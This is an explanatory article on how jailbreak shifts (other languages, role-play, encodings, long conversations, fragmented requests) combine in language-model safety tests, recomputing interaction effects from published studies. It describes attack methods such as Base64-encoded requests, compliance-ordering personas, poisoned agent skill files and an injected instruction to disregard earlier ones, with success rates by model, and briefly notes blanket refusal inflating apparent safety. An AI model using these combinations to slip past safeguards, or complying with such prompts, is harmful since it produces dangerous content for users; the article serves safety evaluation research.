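# Interaction effects when safety shifts are combined in tests of language models

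## What it means for two safety shifts to interact

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained to decline harmful requests. Evaluators check the result by sending a model a set of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. The simplest tests use short, direct requests in English. Many models decline the same request less reliably when it is in another language or part of a role-play, and evaluators have measured many such changes one at a time. Real conversations mix these changes: a user may write in Bengali an hour into a chat, or set up a fictional scene and write in cipher. Two changes interact, in the statistical sense, when the effect of one on the model's behaviour depends on whether the other is present.

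### Why refusals weaken on unfamiliar prompts

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal training as teaching a model either to comply fully with a request or to decline it outright. The developer pairs harmful requests with short refusals and trains the model to reproduce those refusals. The model's decision can then depend heavily on how a request is worded. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, gave the company's o3 model two prompts that asked for identical technical details, one in neutral engineering language and one that made the intent slightly clearer. The model answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other.

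The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A model first learns from a vast and varied body of text (pretraining), then from a much narrower set of safety examples, so it can read and act on some kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* calls this "mismatched generalization", and it fits unusual languages and encodings well. The paper also describes "competing objectives", which arise because the model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse. Some prompts bring these two objectives into conflict, as much role-play does.

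Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no prior safety training to refuse harmful requests. The smaller of their two training runs used 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones. The model then refused direct harmful requests well but did poorly on four unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Its internal representations of those prompts were mixed in with those of harmless requests, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut based on surface features of its training examples. Yet when Wang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each prompt and kept the best, the rate of successful attacks fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it consistently. Some of the drop comes from the selection itself, though, since a model that refuses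 one time in twenty will almost always refuse at least once in 128 tries.

The problem seen in the models of 2023 persists in newer ones. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals learned in text do not always carry over when a current model controls a robot, though each task had only one wording and the samples were small.

### Four shift axes

A shift axis is one way in which a test prompt can differ from the prompts a model met in safety training. Four axes matter most here, and a question about how long to boil an egg is enough to show them:

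- Language: the question comes in Swahili instead of English.
- Role-play framing: the user asks the model to play a ship's cook, and a deckhand in the story puts the question.
- Encoding: the question comes in Morse code.
- Conversation length: the wording stays the same, but the question is the thirtieth message in a long chat about breakfast.

A single shift is a test condition that changes one axis and leaves the others at baseline. A combined shift changes two or more axes in the same prompt or conversation.

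Single shifts are better documented than combined ones. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote 440 unsafe instructions and rewrote each in 20 ways, one change at a time, which added 8,800 prompts. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, lists role play among the changes of style, along with four ciphers and translation into five languages. These changes cover three of the four axes (conversation length is missing), and the benchmark provides a lot of information about what each does alone. It does not include combinations, such as a role-play prompt in Tamil.

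### The two-by-two table

Two axes, role-play and language, can each be at baseline or shifted, which gives four combinations, or cells. Each cell has an unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. We write each rate as p with two digits, the first for role-play and the second for language, where 0 means baseline and 1 means shifted. The numbers below are invented.

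| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | p00 = 2% | p01 = 12% |
| Role-play framing | p10 = 10% | p11 = 35% |

Role-play alone raises the rate by 8 percentage points, and the change of language alone raises it by 10. If the two effects simply added up, the combined cell would stand at 2 + 8 + 10 = 20%. It stands at 35%, which is 15 points more. The general formula is

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

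and here it gives 35 − 10 − 12 + 2 = +15 percentage points. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction on the additive scale by the same expression, with patients' response rates in the place of unsafe answers. Epidemiologists know it as the interaction contrast, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* writes it as a difference between two differences. In English, role-play adds 8 points; in the other language it adds 23; the contrast is the gap between them. Starting from language gives the same answer, because language adds 10 points to a plain request and 25 to a role-play request.

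If only the last cell changes, to 20%, the contrast is zero and the effects are additive. At 15% the contrast is −5 points and the combination is subadditive, the opposite of the superadditive case at 35%. These terms are standard for risk factors that act jointly, as in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*. A combined rate of 15% is still worse than either single shift, because in a subadditive combination the second shift can still do damage, though less than it would have done alone. The pair would be safer than each single shift only if the combined rate fell below 10%.

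### Why all four cells are needed

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, measured a complete table for two models of that year. They sent 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages, with and without an English role-play instruction taken from a public website. The instruction also explicitly ordered the models to comply, so it is not purely role-play. The last row is calculated from the other four with the formula above.

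| Condition | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English, plain | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| English, role-play | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| Nine other languages, plain | 10.19% | 5.96% |
| Nine other languages, role-play | 80.92% | 40.71% |
| Interaction contrast | −0.70 points | +7.45 points |

Deng and colleagues compare the two role-play rows and find that the other languages add 8.86 points for ChatGPT and 12.46 for GPT-4. They conclude that multilingual prompts make the malicious instruction more harmful, which is right about the danger of the combination but does not establish an interaction. On plain requests, changing the language had already added 9.56 points for ChatGPT, so its effect was about the same with or without the role-play. For GPT-4 it had added only 5.01 points, so the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

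Nobody could tell these cases apart without the two plain rows. With 315 prompts, the 72.06% figure alone has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so ChatGPT's contrast of −0.70 points is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4's contrast of +7.45 points looks more reliable, but it is an average across languages that range from −1.59 points in Bengali to +14.60 in Italian.

Averages over an axis cannot replace the individual cell rates either. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, built a benchmark at Tencent that varies language, number of dialogue turns and form of attack, and they discuss the unsafe rates along each of the three separately. Such results show which settings are worse on average, but they do not determine the interaction. Two invented tables illustrate this. In one, the cells p00, p10, p01 and p11 are 2%, 10%, 12% and 20%; in the other they are 6%, 6%,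 8% and 24%. With equal numbers of prompts in each cell, both tables average 6% in English and 16% in the other language, and 7% without role-play and 15% with it. The interaction contrast is zero in the first table and +16 points in the second.

An evaluation that measures only the baseline and each shift alone lacks the rate for both shifts together, so the interaction contrast could be any value that the missing rate allows. Measuring the combined condition takes little extra testing for two axes, but the amount of testing grows quickly with more axes.

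### Refusal rate and unsafe-response rate

The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, can fall without an equal rise in the unsafe-response rate, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. Wei and colleagues labelled answers "unclear" when the model had misunderstood the prompt or wandered off the subject, and this category can be large. Deng and colleagues sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, where "safe" includes harmless answers as well as refusals. When they moved from English to Thai with Llama2-chat, an open model from Meta, the safe share fell from 99.37% to 53.97%, while the unsafe share rose only from 0.63% to 1.59%. The remaining 44.44% of the Thai answers were unnatural or irrelevant. The measured effect of switching to Thai is therefore large if safety is scored by refusals, but small if it is scored by harmful answers.

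Definitions also differ between benchmarks, which makes this worse. Xie and colleagues count a response as a refusal whenever it contains nothing that substantially helps with the unsafe instruction, so most of those invalid Thai answers would count as refusals and the refusal rate would be near 98%. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, count only responses that decline and provide no information. They define the unsafe rate as the share of conversations with at least one violation at or before a given turn. This rate cannot fall as a conversation gets longer, so part of any effect of conversation length comes from the measure itself.

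Newer training methods may reduce refusals without increasing harm. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved from refusal training to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The reward during training is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, while a general, harmless answer to a delicate question can get a high one. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had consistently low unsafe rates but also low usefulness scores, and they suspect that blanket refusal explains part of its apparent safety.

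Whether two shifts appear to interact can depend on which rate is used. If a second shift turns half of a model's refusals into gibberish, a contrast computed from refusal rates will show a large effect, while one computed from unsafe-response rates will show none. The unsafe-response rate is the better guide to harm, and p00 to p11 are always unsafe-response rates. They still need to be read alongside the refusal rate, because a low p11 may mean that the model refused or that it produced nonsense.

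### Two views of combined shifts

One view is that combined shifts compound, so a prompt that is unfamiliar in two ways gets past refusals more often than the two separate effects would predict. The other view is that they mask or weaken each other, because one change interferes with the other or leaves it little to add.

Singhania and colleagues, who varied language and conversation length together, provide evidence for compounding. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied simple prompt changes in pairs and found that most pairs did no better than their parts, while a few reinforced each other. The two papers use different measures. Singhania and colleagues' headline figure, up to 195% more safety vulnerabilities, compares long non-English conversations (p11) with a single turn in English (p00). Bugnot and colleagues test whether a pair beats both of its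 members. Neither measure is the interaction contrast. The invented case with a combined rate of 15% would count as a success on either measure, since 15% is 650% above the baseline of 2% and higher than both 10% and 12%, yet its contrast is −5 points. The choice of measure may explain a good part of the apparent disagreement.

A claim that two shifts compound means little unless the scale is stated, because a table that is superadditive in percentage points can be subadditive in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Whether the model understood the prompt also matters. If a role-play scene in cipher draws few harmful answers, the model may have recognised the request and declined it, or it may have failed to decode the text, which would not protect a more capable successor. Results may also not generalise beyond the setting where they were measured. Deng and colleagues' two models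 gave different contrasts on the same 315 requests, and Bugnot and colleagues found that the outcome for a given pair of changes depended on the model.

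## The case that combined shifts do more damage than their sum

The argument that combined shifts compound starts from mismatched generalization, which means that safety training covers only part of what a model can read. A developer who extends that training to each type of shift separately will still leave out most combinations of shifts. If refusals depend on how closely a prompt resembles the training examples, they are most likely to fail on prompts that differ from those examples in several ways at once.

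### Why covering each shift may not cover the combinations

Mismatched generalization can get worse as models improve. Wei and colleagues sent harmful requests in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow the requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear. GPT-4 was able to follow them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Its ability to read Base64, which its safety training did not cover, made it less safe than the weaker model on these prompts.

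The same problem appears in newer models. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, rewrote text by a fixed letter-substitution rule and taught each model to work with the altered text. They measured each model's scores on ordinary test questions and its unsafe-response rate, both in plain text and under the rule. Gemini 3 Flash learned the rule from examples in the prompt. Its scores on three standard tests changed by at most 7.3 points, while its unsafe-response rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the unsafe-response rate rose from zero to 12.0%. Harmful examples in the teaching material made the effect larger, but the effect also appeared without them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on harmless material went from 1.7% to 40.3%.

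Safe behaviour may also be harder to extend to new situations than other behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments with quadcopter navigation and language-model agents, in which some students imitated a safe teacher and others an unsafe one. Both groups learned their training tasks about equally well, but the safe behaviour carried over less well to new tasks.

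These results all concern one change at a time. Part of the difficulty with combined shifts is how many there are. Suppose a developer cares about ten languages, ten framings, five encodings (including plain text) and five conversation lengths. That makes 10 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 combinations, and the baseline and single shifts account for 1 + 9 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 27 of them, or about 1%. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, similarly argue that a model can learn to handle individual attack techniques without learning to handle them together, and that there are too many combinations for training data to cover.

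A model may still be safe under a combination of shifts that its training did not cover. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in Bengali and in role-play may well refuse them in a Bengali role-play. Even if its refusals weaken there, they might weaken by exactly the sum of the two separate effects. The argument for compounding is incomplete without a reason why one shift should do more damage when the other is present.

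Redundancy could make combined shifts do more damage than their sum. Suppose a model can catch a harmful request either when it reads the request or when it begins to write the answer, and catching it at either point is enough for a refusal. If one shift makes the model miss half of the harmful requests on reading, and another makes it miss half on writing, neither does any damage alone because the model still catches every request at the other point. With both shifts in place, a quarter of the harmful requests get through, if the two kinds of miss are independent. The same effect could also occur with a single safeguard that fails only past a threshold.

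### Combined attacks in 2023

A result from Wei and colleagues fits the redundancy explanation well. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, on 32 harmful prompts with Base64 in the request, the answer, both or neither. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Part in Base64 | GPT-4, unsafe answers of 32 | Claude v1.3, unsafe answers of 32 |
|---|---|---|
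| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Request only | 3 | 0 |
| Answer only | 2 | 1 |
| Request and answer | 11 | 12 |
| Interaction contrast | +7 (22 points) | +11 (34 points) |

Wei and colleagues infer that the opening words of a model's answer help steer it towards a refusal, and that encoding the answer weakens this effect. With so few prompts, GPT-4's contrast is only about two standard errors from zero, but Claude's is nearly four. This is evidence that safeguards can back each other up, but it doesn't test two separate axes, because both changes belong to the encoding axis.

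Their better-known results come from larger combinations. When they joined Base64 with two kinds of instruction that push a model towards compliance, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 56% of the prompts and Claude to 66%. If the three separate increases had simply added to the baseline, the rates would have been 75% for GPT-4 and 54% for Claude. GPT-4 was 19 points below the additive prediction and Claude 12 points above it, but with 32 prompts neither difference is distinguishable from zero. A combination with more elements reached 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude, using 317 further prompts that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks. They concluded that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to defend against, which could be true even if the effects only add up.

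### Language and conversation length together

Singhania and colleagues, at Amazon, varied two of the four main axes and published nearly everything needed to compute an interaction. They tested six models: four sizes of Llama (1 to 70 billion parameters), Mistral Large 2 and Command R+. The languages were English, Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Each conversation opened with one of 1,485 prompts covering seven kinds of harm. People wrote 117 of the prompts, 178 came from Deng and colleagues' benchmark, and language models generated the rest.

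Every conversation ran for five turns. After each reply, another model, Mixtral-8x7B, read the exchange in English and wrote the user's next message, and Amazon Translate translated it into the language under test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged English translations of the replies. The main averages exclude the two smallest Llama models.

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at turn 1 | 21% | 34% |
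| Unsafe by turn 5 | 36% | 62% |

The rate for English at turn 1 is 21%. Switching to Japanese adds 13 points at turn 1, and four further turns add 15 points in English. If the effects were additive, the rate for Japanese at turn 5 would be 21 + 13 + 15 = 49%. It is 62%, 13 points higher. Singhania and colleagues describe the gains as additive in their results but compounding in their conclusion. On the percentage-point scale, their figures support compounding.

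German is the more instructive case because its rate is about the same as the English rate at turn 1 but 7 points worse by turn 5, at 44% against 37% (the English average is 36.6%, which the paper gives as 36% in one place and 37% in another). A single-turn test in German or a five-turn test in English would have missed this extra risk. Singhania and colleagues suspect that safety training data consists mostly of short English conversations. This is the training-coverage argument applied to language and conversation length, but they had no access to the training data to check it.

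The excess comes from more than one or two models. The contrasts below are calculated from the appendix's separate rates for each model. For Mistral Large 2 and Command R+, the appendix prints identical rates at turns 1 and 5 in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, apparently a misprint. The last column therefore uses the appendix's average for non-Latin alphabets, which matches the mean of Hindi and Japanese and seems free of the error.

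| Model | German contrast | Hindi and Japanese contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.0 points | +7.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.1 | +14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.9 | +13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +2.3 | +7.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +7.2 | +12.5 |
| Command R+ | +5.4 | +9.4 |

Each contrast has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the German figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama could be noise. But the contrast is positive in 29 of the 30 pairings of a model with a language for which the appendix has usable figures. The exception is French on the same Llama, at −1.0 point. The 30 contrasts are not independent, because all the contrasts for one model share its two English rates.

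Another finding from Singhania and colleagues may explain part of the excess. An opening refusal tends to protect the rest of the conversation. Only 6.6% of the conversations that began with one turned unsafe later, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. After an opening refusal, the rates in English (3.8%) and Japanese (5.7%) were similar, so nearly all the extra failures in Japanese came from conversations that had started without one. If a change of language prevents the opening refusal, more conversations can turn unsafe in later turns. But the requests that a model refuses at once may simply be the most blatant ones, which it would decline at any turn.

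The study's cumulative rate complicates this picture, because it counts a conversation as unsafe even if the model recovers after one unsafe reply. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of medical conversations in which users declare that they intend to treat themselves, 26.4% of replies were unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, but 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. Five turns also give a model five chances to fail, which could instead explain some of the Amazon excess. Conversation length probably has some effect of its own, since Li and colleagues found in their Tencent benchmark that the rate at each turn rose steadily as conversations went on. Their results do not show whether it rose faster in Chinese than in English.

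The turn-5 cells also differ in more than length. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that the number of turns, the accumulated user messages and the model's earlier replies all change together, and attributes the decline in safety to persistence rather than to turn count alone. In the Amazon study, Mixtral wrote each new message in response to the previous reply, so English and Japanese conversations that began with the same prompt could end up on rather different topics.

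The rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Singhania and colleagues replaced Claude with Llama Guard 3, a model built for safety classification, the turn-5 rates were four to five times lower. After reviewing the labels by hand, they concluded that Llama Guard had missed many real violations. With Llama Guard, non-Latin languages still scored as less safe than Latin ones, but the paper gives no turn-1 rates from this judge, so readers cannot check whether the excess also appears with it.

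A newer study of the same two axes, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), found no sign of compounding. In automated multi-turn conversations with seven commercial models, average jailbreak rates were lower in four African languages than in English. However, the study's single-turn and multi-turn prompts came from different datasets.

### The gpt-oss-20b study and its missing cells

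Shida and colleagues report a much larger jump. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with a format that sets harmful and harmless material side by side for comparison, an expert persona, and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The persona belongs to the role-play axis, while the other two change the format and the task. The comparison format alone succeeded in 1 of 7 harm categories, and adding the self-assessment demand raised that to 5. They call this synergy between techniques that the model resists individually.

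Three elements, each present or absent, give eight cells. The published table has five of them.

| Elements in the prompt | Harm categories breached, of 7 |
|---|---|
| None | missing |
| Comparison format | 1 |
| Persona | missing |
| Self-assessment | missing |
| Comparison format and persona | 2 |
| Comparison format and self-assessment | 5 |
| Persona and self-assessment | 3 |
| All three | 5 |

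The interaction contrast for the comparison format and self-assessment is 5 − 1 − s + b, where s is the number of categories breached with self-assessment alone and b is the number breached at baseline. The table includes neither number. If both are zero, the contrast is +4 categories, which would be strong compounding. If self-assessment alone breaches 4 categories and the baseline is zero, the contrast is zero and the effects are additive. The abstract compares the combination with "individual methods", but the table has a result for only one.

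Persona and self-assessment together breached 3 categories. If adding a persona never makes the model safer, self-assessment alone breached at most 3, and the contrast is at least +1. This favours compounding, but it depends on that assumption and on a margin of one category. The persona shows no sign of compounding, since it adds one category to the comparison format alone and none to the comparison format with self-assessment.

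Seven categories is also a very small sample. A gap at least as wide as 1 of 7 against 5 of 7 would arise by chance about one time in ten, on a two-sided exact test. Shida and colleagues had ten prompts in each category, so they could have reported the share of all 70 prompts that drew harmful answers, a much finer measure. They report only the number of categories breached and do not say how many of the ten prompts had to succeed for a category to count.

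Their explanation is that handling several demands at once overloads the reasoning the model uses to keep track of its safety rules. Unlike an explanation based on missing training coverage, this implies that more room for reasoning should help, even with no new training data. Shida and colleagues doubt that it would, but they did not vary the amount of reasoning.

### Complete tables for more recent models

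Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, measured all four cells on 15 models, including gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their first axis, which is not among the four main axes, is whether the prompt states the harmful request outright or leaves the model to piece it together from fragments. Their second is whether the prompt also contains 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated text from books. This resembles conversation length, although everything arrives in a single prompt.

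Each cell has 100 harmful requests, and an answer counts as unsafe only if an automated judge gives it the top score for fulfilling the request. Fu and colleagues tried three ways of dividing up the requests. The table shows results for the most demanding one, in which the model also has to infer an unstated link. It includes six of the models and the average of all 15. The rates are 100% minus the paper's safety ratios.

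| Model | Outright, short | Outright, long | Fragments, short | Fragments, long | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 2% | 7% | 63% | +54 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 1% | 14% | 60% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 58% | +42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 22% | +14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 9% | 83% | 87% | −5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 45% | 82% | 86% | −41 |
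| Average of 15 models | 0% | 5% | 48% | 60% | +7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern as the German case, but much more strongly. Long surrounding text does no measurable damage when the request is explicit, but it adds 42 percentage points when the model has to assemble the request itself. Testing each change alone would have found rates of 0% and 16%, and would have missed the 58% rate when the two are combined.

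The models differ widely, so the average of +7 points describes few of them. Eight of the 15 contrasts are more than two standard errors above zero, three are more than two below, and four are too close to zero to tell their direction. Some of the negative results were unavoidable because a rate cannot exceed 100%, and the additive prediction for Gemini 3 Flash is 127%. This limit does not explain the result for Qwen3-next-80b-thinking, whose unsafe-response rate on fragments fell from 71% to 36% when the surrounding text grew.

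There is good evidence that the excess damage in gpt-oss-20b reflects mismatched generalization. Fu and colleagues built harmless requests in the same way as the harmful ones, and the model reconstructed every one of them correctly with 64,000 tokens of surrounding text. It could still do the task in the condition where its refusals were weakest.

They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which bears on the overload explanation. On fragmented requests in 16,000 tokens of text, the share of safe responses from gpt-oss-20b rose from 7% at low effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high. In most of the low-effort failures, the model put the fragments together without recognising the result as harmful. So extra reasoning did help the model that Shida and colleagues tested, though on a different kind of prompt.

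More reasoning also reduced the damage from the added text. Averaged over the three ways of dividing up a request, adding 64,000 tokens of surrounding text raised gpt-oss-120b's unsafe-response rate by 60 points at low effort, from 28% to 88%, and by 29 points at high effort, from 8% to 37%. If the unsafe-response rate for explicit requests stays near zero at every level of effort, as it did at the default setting, the interaction is about half as large at high effort as at low effort.

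## The case that combined shifts mask or weaken each other

Three of the 15 models that Fu and colleagues tested did better under a combined shift than the single shifts predict, with a clearly negative interaction contrast. There are three reasons to expect this more widely: a strong shift may already cause most of the failures that a second could add, one change to a prompt may undo the other, and a prompt that is odd in two ways may make the model more likely to detect an attack.

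### Why a second shift may add little

The effect of a second shift is limited mostly by how many requests the model still refuses under the first. Suppose that a model answers no harmful requests at baseline, 60% in a role-play and 20% in encoded form. The two effects add up to 80%, but encoding can raise the combined rate only through the 40% of requests that the model still refuses in the role-play. If encoding works on a fifth of those, as it does on requests in general, the combined rate is 68% and the contrast is −12 points. If it works only on requests for which role-play already works, the combined rate stays at 60% and the contrast is −20 points. Heavy overlap is plausible because some requests are borderline, and the model will answer them after almost any change of wording. A role-play instruction can also be so effective that the language of the request hardly matters.

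This kind of saturation needs at least one strong shift. If two shifts have rates of 3% and 2% on their own, independent effects give a combined rate of 4.94%, which no practical test could distinguish from their sum of 5%.

One change can undo another before the model sees the prompt. For example, a translator may fix a scrambled sentence while translating it, so the prompt ends up changed only in language. If both changes remain, the text may be too garbled for the model to understand, which leaves it with no harmful request to answer.

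A well-known trick is the clearest example of how oddity could make a model more likely to refuse. A model may have learned to refuse requests that use the trick, so it might answer a harmful request in a subtler disguise but refuse the same request when the trick is added.

Saturation can reduce the second shift's contribution to zero, but it cannot push the combined rate below the rate for the stronger shift alone. A lower combined rate means that one change destroyed or weakened the other, or that the combination alerted the model.

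### Twelve prompt changes in 132 ordered pairs

Bugnot and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this view. They wrote instructions for 12 kinds of rewriting, including translation, encryption, a fictional scene, an assigned role and a false premise (which they call "gaslighting"). They then applied every ordered pair of different rewritings, 132 in all, to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. A language model did the first rewriting, then applied the second to the result. They tested DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. An attack counted as successful only if automated judges found the answer both unsafe and responsive to the original request.

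Most of the changes did little alone. The table shows five of the 12, and its last row is calculated from the published rates.

| Change applied alone | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scene | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False premise | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Assigned role | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
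| Average of all 12 | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Average without the fictional scene | 7.3% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

A pair of rewritings counted as successful if both were recognisable in the final prompt and the pair's success rate exceeded that of each rewriting alone. Only 5–14% of pairs met both conditions, depending on the model.

Adding the fictional scene after a weaker change usually raised that change's success rate. But Bugnot and colleagues report that these pairs still succeeded less often than the fictional scene alone, and that pairs with the scene first succeeded even less often. Saturation cannot explain a drop below the scene's own success rate, so the added change seems to have weakened the scene's effect.

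Prompt injection, here an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, gives a clearer example. Alone, it succeeded on 0.4% of requests with DeepSeek and on none with the other two models. Bugnot and colleagues paired it separately with translation, encryption, paraphrasing and scattered symbols. Both changes were still present in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts. The average success rate was only 0.76%, compared with 5.1% across the three models for those four changes without prompt injection. This difference fits the idea that a familiar trick makes a model more likely to refuse, though the study did not test why the rate fell.

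The order of the changes mattered a great deal. When scattered symbols came first, most pairs produced no prompts in which both changes were still recognisable. Pairs with a false premise kept both changes in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average. Much of this loss happens during rewriting, before the target model receives the prompt, so it is weak evidence about refusals. A tester who writes a role-play prompt directly in Tamil would not face the problem.

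The range of 5–14% also understates the success rate among the pairs that were kept. Bugnot and colleagues first removed every pair with fewer surviving prompts than the median, which left about 66, but their formula still divides by all 132. About 7 to 18 pairs therefore succeeded on each model, or 10–28% of those that remained.

They conclude that no pair improved on both its members in all three models. However, one of their tables marks a false premise followed by a fictional scene as a gain on all three, which contradicts the conclusion unless the table compares the pair with the false premise alone. Even if combinations do fail to transfer between models, single prompts often fail to transfer too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that only 151 of 3,212 single prompts, or 4.7%, worked at least nine times in ten on each of twelve models.

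Few of the 132 ordered pairs concern the axes that matter most here. If scattered symbols count as encoding, 16 pairs combine two of language, role-play and encoding, but no pair varies conversation length.

### What it means to beat the stronger single shift

To see how beating both members relates to additivity, call the higher of the two single rates m and the lower one s. The interaction contrast can then be written as

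(p11 − m) − (s − p00)

If the combined shifts do no more damage than the stronger shift alone, p11 − m is zero or negative. If the weaker shift also does some damage alone, s − p00 is positive. The contrast is then negative, so the pair is subadditive.

Beating the stronger member does not show that a pair is superadditive, because that requires a margin of more than s − p00, where s is the weaker member's rate and p00 is the baseline rate. On GPT-4 Turbo, a false premise combined with a fictional scene would need a rate above 46.6% to beat the stronger member, but above 56.4% to be superadditive, assuming a baseline of zero.

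At face value, the study supports the masking view more strongly than its headline suggests. At least 72% of the pairs left after filtering did no better than their stronger member alone, and some of the successful pairs may also have been subadditive.

Inferring subadditivity from a pair's failure to score above its stronger member requires both single shifts to raise the rate above the baseline, but the paper reports no rate for unmodified requests. Prompt injection and scattered symbols, which appear in 42 of the 132 pairs, each scored 0.0% on both OpenAI models, so they cannot have raised the rate on those models. The problem is small if the baseline was close to zero, as the study assumes, because the contrast could then be positive only for pairs that scored just below their stronger member.

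The comparison also uses different sets of requests. Bugnot and colleagues measured each single change on all 520 requests, but each pair only on the requests for which both changes survived. Suppose a fictional scene works on 60% of all requests but on 80% of those that survive a second rewriting. A combined rate of 70% would look like a gain of 10 points, even though the second rewriting had lowered the rate by 10 points on the surviving requests. If the surviving requests were harder than average, the error would go the other way. Remeasuring the single changes on the surviving requests would remove the problem.

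Small differences are also unreliable. On DeepSeek, a pair needed 134 surviving prompts to be kept, and with that many prompts a rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Any margin was enough for success, so some successes and some failures were probably due to chance. Many of the failures must also have been small. On GPT-4 Turbo, the 11 changes other than the fictional scene average 3.4%, so a typical pair of them could be subadditive by at most about 7 points even if the combined prompt never worked.

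### What newer tests show

The three target models are old, but masking also appears in current ones. In *Poisoned Skills*, Manjusha and Emani (2026) placed a persona prompt, strengthened with other attack text, in an instruction file that an AI agent loads at startup. They asked seven open models 270 forbidden questions, first with neutral instructions and then with the persona. In another condition, they also respelled the questions phonetically.

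One cell is missing because phonetic spelling was not tested without the persona. The contrast still has an upper limit, because a success rate cannot be below zero. The last column gives that limit, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Neutral | Persona | Persona and phonetic spelling | Highest possible contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 68.9% | 69.3% | +0.4 points |
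| Ling 3.0 Flash | 0.7% | 67.4% | 58.1% | −8.5 |
| Mistral Small | 1.5% | 59.3% | 36.7% | −21.1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.0% | 49.6% | 34.4% | −15.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 31.9% | 0.4% | −31.5 |
| Phi-4 | 0.0% | 22.6% | 1.5% | −21.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.1% | 13.7% | 10.0% | −2.6 |
| Average | 0.5% | 44.8% | 30.1% | −14.2 |

The average contrast is therefore −14.2 points or lower, whatever phonetic spelling does alone. For Llama 4 Maverick, adding phonetic spelling almost cancelled the effect of the persona text. Manjusha and Emani could not tell whether such models failed to read the spelling or recognised the request and refused it. They also reformatted the persona text in this condition, which may have weakened it. Their other disguise, an invisible change to the spacing, left the average almost unchanged at 43.4%. Here the lack of a test of the disguise alone does matter, because the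 effects would be close to additive if the spacing did nothing by itself.

Two parts of a prompt that compound each other's effects can mask each other when a third part is added. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a suffix of task instructions, and tested all eight combinations on four open models. The scenario and suffix compounded strongly when the persona was absent, with a contrast of +35.0 points, but the contrast was −9.2 points when it was present. The uncertainty around these figures is wide. Saturation is a likely reason for the change, since a persona that already produces many harmful answers leaves less room for the other parts to add more. All three parts belong to the role-play axis, so the experiment does not show what happens between axes.

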